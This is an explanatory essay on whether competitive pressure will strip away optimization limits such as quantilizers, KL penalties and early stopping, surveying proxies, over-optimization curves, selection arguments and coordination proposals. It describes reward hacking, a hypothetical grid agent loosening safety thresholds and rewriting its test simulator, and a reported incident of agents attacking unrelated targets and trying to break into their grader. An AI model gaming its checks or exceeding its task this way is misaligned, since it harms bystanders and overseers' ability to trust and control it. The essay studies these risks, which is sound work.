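# Will competition remove limits on how hard AI systems optimize?

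## What mild optimization is, and the objection from competition

Mild optimization is an approach to AI design in which a system settles for a good result instead of pursuing the best attainable one. AI safety researchers took up the idea because people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and a system that pursues an incomplete goal to the extreme can damage the things that goal leaves out. A common objection is that competition will remove such limits, whatever their merits, because developers, firms and states that drop them will outperform those that keep them.

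### Proxies and over-optimization

A school system wants its pupils to be well educated, but officials can't measure education directly, so they track scores on standardized tests. The test score is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The true objective is good education, which the proxy only partly captures. When schools first work to raise scores, pupils may well learn more too, since much of what helps on a test is worth knowing. After those gains are used up, schools drill for the test and neglect what it doesn't cover, and scores keep rising while education stalls and eventually gets worse. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein, in *Jascha's blog*, uses this example to illustrate a pattern he sees almost everywhere that people become very efficient at hitting a target.

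Over-optimization means optimizing a proxy so far that the true objective stops improving or gets worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term more narrowly, only for the range where a higher proxy score strictly lowers the true one. Reward hacking, a related term, means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly through a single bonus and never finishing the race.

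Chatbots have the same problem. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is the proxy for the true objective, which is people's actual preferences.

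Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the pushing goes on. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of that size, so they let one large reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. Then they optimized a language model against the small ones and watched the large one's score, which rose at first and later fell. In the simplest version the language model writes *n* answers and keeps whichever the proxy ranks first. There the true score followed the curve

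$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where *d* measures how far the resulting behaviour has moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. While *d* is small the α term dominates and the score climbs; later the β term drags it back down. The "humans" in this experiment were a model too, so it is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak lies with real people.

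### Optimization limits

A maximizer is a system that picks whatever scores highest on the proxy. An optimization limit is any device that makes a system stop short of that. Researchers have proposed or built several.

The oldest version of mild optimization comes from economics. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described a decision maker who starts with an aspiration level, an idea of how good an option ought to be, then searches until an option meets it and takes that one. He called this satisficing. For example, someone who sells a house to the first bidder above a fixed price is a satisficer. Simon meant it as a description of people and firms, who lack the information and computing power to find the optimum. AI safety researchers borrowed it as a design for machines that might be able to find the optimum but shouldn't. A known flaw in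 this design is that a satisficer accepts anything above its threshold, and building a maximizer is a very effective way to get above it.

Quantilizing is partly an attempt to fix that problem. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper, which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of actions, such as one that weights actions by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Bizarre actions are rare in the base distribution, so the quantilizer takes them fairly rarely, and delegating the job to a maximizer could count as bizarre.

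How mild a quantilizer is depends on the base distribution as much as on *q*. Suppose the base distribution holds ten equally likely actions. The top tenth is then one action, so by Carey's exact definition a 0.1-quantilizer always takes the top-ranked action, as a maximizer choosing among the same ten would. At *q* = 0.3 it takes each of the top three a third of the time, and at *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer is milder than a maximizer only when there are more actions to choose from. With a thousand equally likely actions, it draws from the best hundred, so a freak action at the very top has a 1% chance of being chosen. Taylor turned this into a guarantee about expected harm.

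Nobody sells a quantilizer, and *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls how to train one an open problem. Carey did train approximate quantilizers on two simple control tasks and a pinball game, so the difficulty is in training one that is something like a modern language model.

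The KL penalty, by contrast, is everyday engineering. It is a charge in training for drifting from a reference model, usually the version of the model that existed before this round of training began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard form. In place of the reward model's score *r* alone, training maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

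where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The number β, which has nothing to do with the β in the curve above, sets the size of the charge. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

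The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given. Some developers and theorists set a fixed limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it.

The penalty is used because a reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, and its scores become less reliable the more an answer differs from those in the sample. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, used the penalty partly to keep the trained model within the range where the reward model was still valid. Without some restraint of this kind, training can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in badly wrong answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length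 guide to the method. The same book says that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

Early stopping is cruder. The developer holds some data back from training, tests the model on it as training proceeds, and stops when the results begin to worsen, even if the training score is still rising. In an example reproduced in the RLHF guide, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and built one reward model for training and another for testing. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Early stopping and the KL penalty may have much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a larger penalty worked like an earlier stop. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

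A cap on training fixes the stopping point in advance. Sohl-Dickstein suggests a maximum number of parameters, or a maximum amount of training computation, for any AI system. A cap needs no held-back data, and an outsider can state it as a single number, but it is crude. He also lists the opposite remedy, making models larger, because very large models often fit their training data closely without getting worse at anything else.

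### What a limit costs

The performance cost of a limit, also called the alignment tax or safety tax, is the capability, speed or money a developer gives up by keeping it. A quantilizer with a small *q* and a large base distribution usually passes over the top-ranked action, even when that action is both excellent and harmless. When MIRI announced the idea, it conceded that such agents reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI. A stronger KL penalty can mean more training steps to reach the same point, and the developer has to run the reference model alongside the new one to compute the penalty.

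How much a developer loses by limiting optimization depends on whether one looks at the proxy score or the true objective. Stopping before the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues found gives up real improvement. Stopping at the peak gives up nothing that users care about, although the proxy score will still be lower than that of a rival who kept going. In a simplified model of RLHF, Aouad and colleagues found that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. If the budget grows more slowly, the developer misses out on improvement, and if it grows faster, the developer risks over-optimizing. In a live system, developers can't measure the true objective well, so they don't know where the peak is. A careful developer will therefore tend to stop a little early and lose some performance.

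### The objection in four premises

The objection from competition is easiest to examine in steps.

1. Keeping a limit costs performance.
2. Rewards, such as customers, investment or military advantage, go to the better performer.
3. Whoever keeps the limit can remove it cheaply.
4. Nobody can make everyone keep it.

So developers will remove the limits.

The first two premises give developers a motive to remove the limit, and the third gives them the means. The fourth rules out the one thing that might restrain them all together. The argument applies even if developers are careful and agree about the danger. A firm might sincerely prefer that all firms keep the limit and still lose ground if it alone does so.

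Premise 3 looks strong for the limits described above, because each is set by a number that somebody chose: an aspiration level, a value of *q*, a value of β, or a stopping point. Setting β to zero takes one edit to a training configuration, and Gao and colleagues did so for all their reinforcement-learning runs except those that tested the penalty. An aspiration level can drift without anyone deciding to abolish it. Simon observed that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful, and he thought that a satisficer who keeps adjusting might, in the long run, make the same choices as an optimizer that accounts for the cost of searching. Caps on training fit the premise less well. Exceeding one requires no new invention, but the extra computation costs money, and a great deal of it at the largest scales.

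Developers have dropped the KL penalty in some recent work. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects from 2025 that trained language models to reason without it. Hu and colleagues used no KL term, and Yu and colleagues removed it deliberately, arguing that a model may move far from its starting point if it reasons better as a result. Removing a limit to improve performance is much what the objection predicts, but these cases support it less than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues scored answers by fixed rules, which usually leave less room for gaming than a learned reward model does. A team in that position may have had little use for the penalty, whether or not it had rivals.

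Opponents of the objection have three main replies, and each denies a different premise. The first denies premise 1 in the cases that matter, holding that a well-chosen limit helps a developer at least as much as it hurts. The second denies premise 4, holding that governments, or developers acting together, can enforce a limit on everyone. The third grants that competition may eventually remove the limits but holds that developers need them only for a time. It denies premise 2 for that period, since a developer with a lead can perform somewhat worse than it could without losing the rewards to a rival.

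## The case that competition will remove the limits

The most developed argument that competition gradually removes restraints on AI concerns a related restraint, letting AI systems advise people but not act for them. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, makes it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly in reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had distinguished tools from agents, both of which calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, and the person can use it or ignore it, whereas an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. Gwern argues that a world of tools would be unstable, because anyone who switched to agents would get systems that were more intelligent and worth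 more money.

### Why tools lose to agents

The economic half of the argument is mostly about speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If human checking takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. The checker also becomes a bigger obstacle as the software improves. If the software takes nine minutes over a task and the checker takes one, the checker uses a tenth of the total time. Once the software is nine times faster, the checker uses half, and the firm has much more to gain by removing the checker.

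People who check an AI's work may also stop being useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern concedes that laws or the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but says the pressure to adopt them "will always be there."

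The other half of the argument is that agents are more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to report an answer and do nothing else, so it does at least as well as a tool, and better when acting helps. Gwern argues that the same reasoning applies to learning, because a system that chooses which examples to study, or how long to work on a problem, learns more than one given a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain.

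Gwern grants that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train. The claim that agents always match or beat tools also depends on the agent having enough data to learn when to stop acting.

### From agency to optimization strength

A restraint on agency governs what happens to an answer after the system finds it, while an optimization limit governs how hard the system searches. Karnofsky's tool is a maximizer because it looks for the top-scoring action, even though it leaves a person to carry it out. A quantilizer limits its optimization but can still be an agent that acts without asking anyone. Gwern's argument about restraints on agency therefore applies only partly to optimization limits.

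The point about speed hardly applies to limits on optimization. A quantilizer doesn't have to wait for a person, and a KL penalty makes training more expensive but doesn't slow the finished model down.

The argument that agents can do everything tools can has a close parallel for maximizers and quantilizers, but it holds only for the proxy score. A maximizer choosing among the same actions as a quantilizer can always take the one the quantilizer would have taken, so its proxy score is never lower. Its score on the true objective may well be lower. A system with no fixed limit would do at least as well as a limited one if it could learn to stop at the best point. Under Gwern's condition, however, it needs data that show when to stop, and over-optimization happens because developers lack good data on the true objective. Go doesn't have this problem because winning is both the score and the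 true objective.

AlphaGo's rise is more troubling for defenders of limits, because it became superhuman by moving away from how people play. A quantilizer can take any particular action at most 1/*q* times as often as its base distribution does. Suppose the base distribution consists of expert human moves and *q* is 0.1. A move that experts choose once in ten thousand positions would be played at most once in a thousand, however good it is. A base distribution that people trust because it resembles their own behaviour therefore also keeps the system close to what people already do.

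### DeepMind's judgement

The most direct support for premise 1, that limits reduce performance, comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which would itself bear the loss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the laboratory hopes to prevent severe harm from systems that match highly skilled adults at most mental work. Shah and colleagues see the appeal of satisficers and quantilizers, because a system probably has to optimize harder to discover a way of reward hacking than to discover the behaviour its designers want. But they expect such designs to carry "a significant performance cost", because the limit restricts planning and execution uniformly, and they do not expect the safety gained to be worth it.

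This is informed opinion, stated in a few lines of a very long paper, and Shah and colleagues do not measure the cost. They discuss limits that operate at inference time, while the finished system is in use, so their judgement does not cover the KL penalty or early stopping, which operate during training. They also say that most of the methods in that part of the paper are untested in frontier systems, and that experiments are needed to find out whether such methods can compete.

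Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system plans. A coding agent that writes its own tests and then writes code to pass them can learn to write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues, whose work the paper describes, trained an agent whose tests earned no reward from the code's later success. An overseer instead rewarded the tests for looking useful, which kept the agent from learning to write easy ones. Shah and colleagues expect this limit to reduce performance too, but they think this kind of approval could make the loss smaller.

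Their view of agency is nearly the opposite of Gwern's. They suggest making AI systems more like tools, with well-defined tasks and resources. They argue that this would sacrifice fairly little, because work such as curing diseases requires expertise but rarely full autonomy. For this argument they rely on Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern lists as the opposing view. So two of the main sources for the objection disagree about which restraints would sacrifice a lot.

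### Gradual loosening, and successors without limits

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at MIRI, raised two further problems that concern quantilizers directly. The first starts from the guarantee that makes quantilizers attractive. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain it, developers first find a base distribution in which the proxy overstates the true value of an action by no more than *c* on average. They don't know which actions account for the error. In the worst case it all lies in the top fraction *q*, the part from which the quantilizer chooses, so

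$$\text{expected overestimate} \le \frac{c}{q}.$$

Developers can therefore decide on an acceptable risk, *r*, and set *q* to *c*/*r*. If *c* is 0.01 on some scale of value, keeping the top tenth of actions limits the expected overestimate to 0.1. Keeping only the top hundredth raises the proxy score further, but it also raises that limit to 1.

Demski and Garrabrant object that *r* is adjustable. Raising it, which makes *q* smaller, seems to improve performance but also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The failure can be sudden because a proxy may match the true objective closely for all ordinary actions and diverge from it only for extreme ones. Tests at a low *r* would then not reveal the problem at a higher *r*.

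If they are right, competition can make a limit ineffective without anyone deciding to remove it. A firm lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.05, sees better results and keeps the change. Its rival does the same, and both go on to 0.02. The possible error grows at each step, but the firms observe only their results. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether real systems fail this abruptly. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured was smooth, so a developer with a good measure of the true objective would have had time to turn back.

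The second problem arises when AI systems improve themselves or build other systems. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilize. The limit governs how the system chooses but isn't part of its goal. If the proxy is profit, a successor that maximizes profit will usually score higher than one that quantilizes. The base distribution gives some protection, but less for a system that imitates AI engineers, who normally work on building stronger optimizers.

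Stuart Armstrong similarly argued in a LessWrong post, *Tools want to become agents*, that for almost any goal, the best plan a capable tool could offer its owner would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. One commenter worried more that owners might gradually make a tool more like an agent because each step seemed sensible at the time.

### The selection argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that restraints can disappear even if no one wants them to. He borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because they differ from one another, developers build new systems by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers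 adopt some far more widely than others.

Hendrycks also refers to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Its standard form is

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

To apply the equation to optimization limits, let *z* be the tightness of a system's limit and *w* the number of its successors, including imitations by other firms. A bar marks an average, and Δ*z* is the change in tightness from a system to its successors. If tightly limited systems tend to have fewer successors, the first term is negative and lowers the average tightness. The second term covers changes made between versions. It is positive if developers tighten the limits and negative if quantilizers build successors that don't quantilize.

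Hendrycks gives a general reason to expect the first term to be negative. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may break the law only rarely, but having that option means it will generally do better, and firms with less successful designs will copy it. This resembles Gwern's argument that an agent can do everything a tool can, and it has the same gap when applied to optimization limits, because extra options help a system only if it can tell which of them are good.

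Hendrycks argues that the history of AI shows this process has already begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was more capable and much harder to understand, and large language models have developed abilities that their makers did not foresee. In his view, developers gave up control at each step because they were competing to build the most impressive models. This history shows that people will accept less transparency in return for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition removes limits, because Deep Blue was transparent as a result of the methods of its day, so later developers did not have to remove a safeguard to build less transparent systems.

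In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. People with foresight choose which systems to keep, and they may well choose docile ones, even in a ruthless market. Choosing docile systems would make the first term of the Price equation positive. Hendrycks grants that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on. The two sides disagree largely about what developers and their customers select for.

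### Researchers, firms and states

The pressure to drop limits acts on researchers, firms and states in different ways. Researchers compete over benchmarks, which are standard tests that rank AI systems by score. A benchmark is itself a proxy, so in theory limits should be hardest to keep here. There is little direct evidence of this. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) counts a contest for the best test scores among the races in AI, but he was writing in August, when he thought the leading developers had more or less paused.

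Firms compete for customers and capital. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. He says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which firms compete on safety. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubted that the industry would slow down, citing its competing incentives.

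States compete for military advantage, and in the United States the pressure to move fast is official policy. The US Department of War (2026) wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The secretary of war, who signed the strategy, wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In June, President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

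Hendrycks describes how wartime leaders might rationally risk losing control of autonomous weapons, even if that could mean human extinction. They might estimate a 10% chance of losing control if they use the weapons and a 100% chance of losing the war if they don't.

The January strategy is mainly about speed, and a limit that did not delay a model's release could satisfy the 30-day rule. But the secretary also wants future funding to depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. These measures are proxies, and an office whose budget depends on them has a reason to prefer systems that raise them.

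People inside the leading companies confirm that the pressure exists. In July 2026, employees of several of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the signature count on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Leo Gao and John Schulman, two of the three researchers who measured over-optimization in the experiment described earlier. Gao commented that no actor is willing to stop alone.

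Their testimony deserves weight because they see the decisions being made. It is also convenient for executives, since it helps explain why their own companies have not slowed down. The statement is about the pace of research, though, and a company could develop new models as fast as its rivals and still limit how hard each one optimizes.

### What the case assumes

Most of the evidence for the objection comes from other restraints, such as human approval, transparency and the speed of research. The closest example of developers abandoning an optimization limit is dropped KL penalties, and those developers may have stopped needing them. The objection assumes that competition will remove optimization limits as it does other restraints. That is plausible for limits that make a product worse, but much less plausible for those that stop training near the point where further optimization would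 harm users. Neither Gwern's argument nor DeepMind's judgement establishes which kind is more common. Finding out would require measuring how much limits worsen products.

The pressure to remove a limit also depends on how large an advantage removing it gives, so even constant pressure can be weak. If a limit makes a system 1% worse, a firm might keep it for years to protect its reputation or out of caution, unless buyers notice small differences or the leading firm wins nearly the whole market. Researchers use formal models of races to study when a small gap is enough to change what rivals do.

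The objection also depends on when the harm arrives and who suffers it. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of software trading too fast for people to step in before the losses mount. Those losses fell on Knight itself, and a market in which reckless firms quickly ruin themselves will tend to favour careful ones. Competition can remove limits only if a firm that optimizes too hard collects its rewards before the damage appears, or if the damage falls mostly on other people.

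## Three replies: limits that pay, limits that are enforced, limits needed only for a time

The first reply is that a careful developer has the better product, because it stops optimizing before doing more would make things worse for its customers. Gao and colleagues' curve supports this for chatbots. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, giving conditions under which a system of suitably limited capability does better than both an idle system and a perfect optimizer, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

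### Goldilocks' law

In the model, a designer cares about outcomes, each of which has a true value *v*. The designer can't write *v* down in full, so they give the AI system a proxy score *s* instead. The system has the exact probability of each outcome under each policy (a complete plan of action), and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Both *v* and *s* depend only on outcomes, not on how the system reached them, which is what "consequentialist" means in the paper's title.

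One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so a capable agent loosens the thresholds. It also rewrites the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Both changes raise the proxy score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would do little harm, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

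Marklund and colleagues compare the system with two baselines. The first, *V*₀, is the best expected value of a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true objective. They describe such a policy as useless but benign, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. The second is the value a perfect optimizer produces when it pursues an arbitrary goal. They take this to be far lower, since a world rearranged for an arbitrary purpose is unlikely to suit people. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a threshold *T* between the two baselines.

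How good must the proxy be before a perfect optimizer is safe? Their answer is a lower bound on the information about *v* that the proxy must contain, in bits:

$$I(v;s) \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(T)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and ε is a number slightly above the average result of optimizing an arbitrary goal. Bern(*x*) is a coin flip that lands heads with probability *x*. The factor 1/*p* appears because any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the system needs a long list of them.

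With *T* at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would have to collect more than two billion choices.

The bound is very sensitive to *p*, however. If *p* is one in ten, the formula requires only 23 bits. The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the system can't use what it learns about how bad one blackout is to judge another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the system generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that *p* may still be tiny, because the outcomes in a group are probably either all attainable or all unattainable. This argument is less convincing for a group as broad as "the grid keeps running", which is much easier to reach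 than any particular history of the grid.

Goldilocks' law describes what happens when the designer adds a limit. The system now draws its policy at random from a distribution *P*, which it chooses to maximize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}[s(\pi)] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

*P*₀ is an even spread over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing, and λ is the optimization pressure. The formula is the usual KL penalty with the weight on the proxy term instead of the KL term, so a high λ means a loose limit. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits about the true objective the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero give an expected true value higher than *V*₀, provided the policies in *P*₀ sometimes differ in true value. A perfect optimizer with the same proxy would fall below *T* whenever the proxy has too little information to satisfy the earlier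 bound. In that case, the limited system does better than both no optimization and perfect optimization.

A short calculation shows why a little pressure helps. Under this rule, the probability of each policy is proportional to its probability in *P*₀ times $e^{\lambda s}$. When λ is small, this gives

$$\text{expected true value} \approx V_0 + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,v),$$

where the covariance is positive if policies with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true value. Even a poor proxy can meet that test. As λ grows, the system concentrates on the few policies with the very highest scores, and a tendency that holds across all policies says little about those few.

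Suppose there are 1,000 policies, each with a proxy score and a true value. Both are 0 for 500 of the policies and 1 for another 499. The remaining policy is disastrous, with a proxy score of 2 but a true value of −1.

| Pressure λ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.98 | −0.96 |

A firm at λ = 3 has a much better product than a rival at λ = 10, but real competitors are more likely to be choosing between 3 and 3.5. To a firm that sees only the proxy score, every increase will look like progress. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but doesn't show how to find it. The guaranteed gain over *V*₀ may also be tiny, and a system only slightly better than a useless one would not win many customers.

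Marklund and colleagues say that limiting a system's capability also limits the value it can produce, and that reducing the risk without losing that value is an open problem. They suggest updating the proxy as the system works, for example by letting the system ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. A firm that did this well could safely optimize harder, and so would have a good reason to loosen its limit.

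### Bounded services

Drexler (2019) also makes this reply in *Reframing Superintelligence*, the report DeepMind's researchers relied on when they argued for more tool-like systems. Drexler argues that customers want services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every skill. Developers can build each service from components trained for narrow tasks. When customers want something new, developers can build another service, and AI systems can gradually take over that development work. Together the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, so Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to build such an agent.

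He also expects the services to be better engineered. Developers can test components separately, reuse those that work, and have independent systems check each other's proposals. They can also pool experience. A thousand self-driving cars gather driving experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and the developer can spread the cost of training across all of them.

Drexler partly accepts Gwern's argument about speed. He expects competition to put AI systems in direct control of fast, tactical decisions, including missile defence and financial trading. He thinks people can keep control of strategic decisions, which depend more on quality than on speed, without falling behind. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could scan them and pick one by instinct.

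Drexler, however, would limit the scope of a system's task, not how hard the system pursues it. He even regards strong optimization as a safeguard, because optimizing a system for one narrow task tends to remove abilities the task doesn't need. His argument therefore gives some reason to think customers can do without open-ended agents, but much less reason to think they would accept a translation or design service that deliberately gave them less than the best result it could produce.

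Narrow services can also over-optimize a bad proxy. Drexler mentions AI systems that make games more addictive or choose messages for their appeal regardless of truth, and he expects "enormous scope" for advanced systems to please the people they harm. He also thinks general agents will probably appear unless someone actively prevents it, because many people want to build them and advanced services would make them easier to build. In September 2026, Amodei contrasted current models with those of 2023, which were too weak to act coherently as agents. That suggests a stronger pull towards agents than Drexler expected, although an agent that does one bounded job for a customer is still consistent with his view.

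### Harm to other people

Even the limit that best serves a firm's customers may be too loose for everyone else. In the incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to break into the system grading their performance. Amodei says the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that loss would fall on people who had never bought anything from the developer.

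Gao and colleagues' curve shows how this weakens the argument from self-interest. Let the value to customers be *d*(α − β*d*), as before, and suppose each unit of *d* also does harm γ to bystanders. Customers are best off at *d* = α/(2β), but total value, net of that harm, is highest at *d* = (α − γ)/(2β). With α = 10, β = 1 and γ = 4, these points are 5 and 3. A firm that stops at 3 offers its customers a product worth 21, while a rival that goes on to 5 offers one worth 25 but raises the harm to bystanders from 12 to 20. Self-interest therefore gives a firm reason to stop at 5, but not at 3.

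Uncertainty about when to stop makes matters worse, because a firm loses business almost at once if it stops too early but may not learn of the damage for years if it goes too far.

### Agreeing on restraint

When a limit does cost something, its defenders can argue that firms don't have to bear the cost alone. Suppose two firms each gain 3 if both keep a limit and 1 if neither does, while a firm that drops it alone gains 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each firm then does better by dropping the limit, whatever the other does, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of more than 1 for dropping the limit would make keeping it the better choice in every case. If dropping the limit alone brings only 2, the firms face an assurance problem instead. No fine is necessary, because each firm prefers to keep the limit as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

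Amodei thinks firms can make some progress by setting an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how his "race to the top" is supposed to work. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some job candidates choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the firms they turned down why they did so. Once a few have, he says, those firms almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

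In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like that of employees. By 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had called this "a great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to a post by the blogger Manton Reece, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The promise, at least, was copied quickly. Hosting evaluators probably costs a developer much less than selling a weaker model does. Outsiders can also easily tell whether a company hosts evaluators, but few customers or journalists could find out how large a KL penalty it uses. Researchers who work there could, so this kind of limit seems more likely to help a company hire than to help it sell.

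Amodei's account of the mechanism describes the company he runs, and it gives no figures or named cases. He accepts that a company has the most influence on its rivals when it leads. But staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, and he says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

Amodei's case for coordination goes further. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Two developments in 2026 changed his mind about slowing down. Around the summer, AI systems began helping to build their successors, and progress became drastically faster. Then OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, which he believes every leading developer should treat as if it had happened to them.

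He proposes three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators so that others could verify its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, even though compliance would be hard to check. He believes coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the US lead. Keeping the US lead is plausible only if China also slows down or the American slowdown is short.

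*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop certain work when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, and it describes four versions that differ in how binding they are. In the loosest, only public pressure holds a developer to its pause. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In a third, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all of the companies pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Only this last version is clearly a counterexample to the premise that nobody can make everyone keep a limit, because a developer can leave the other arrangements if leaving is profitable enough.

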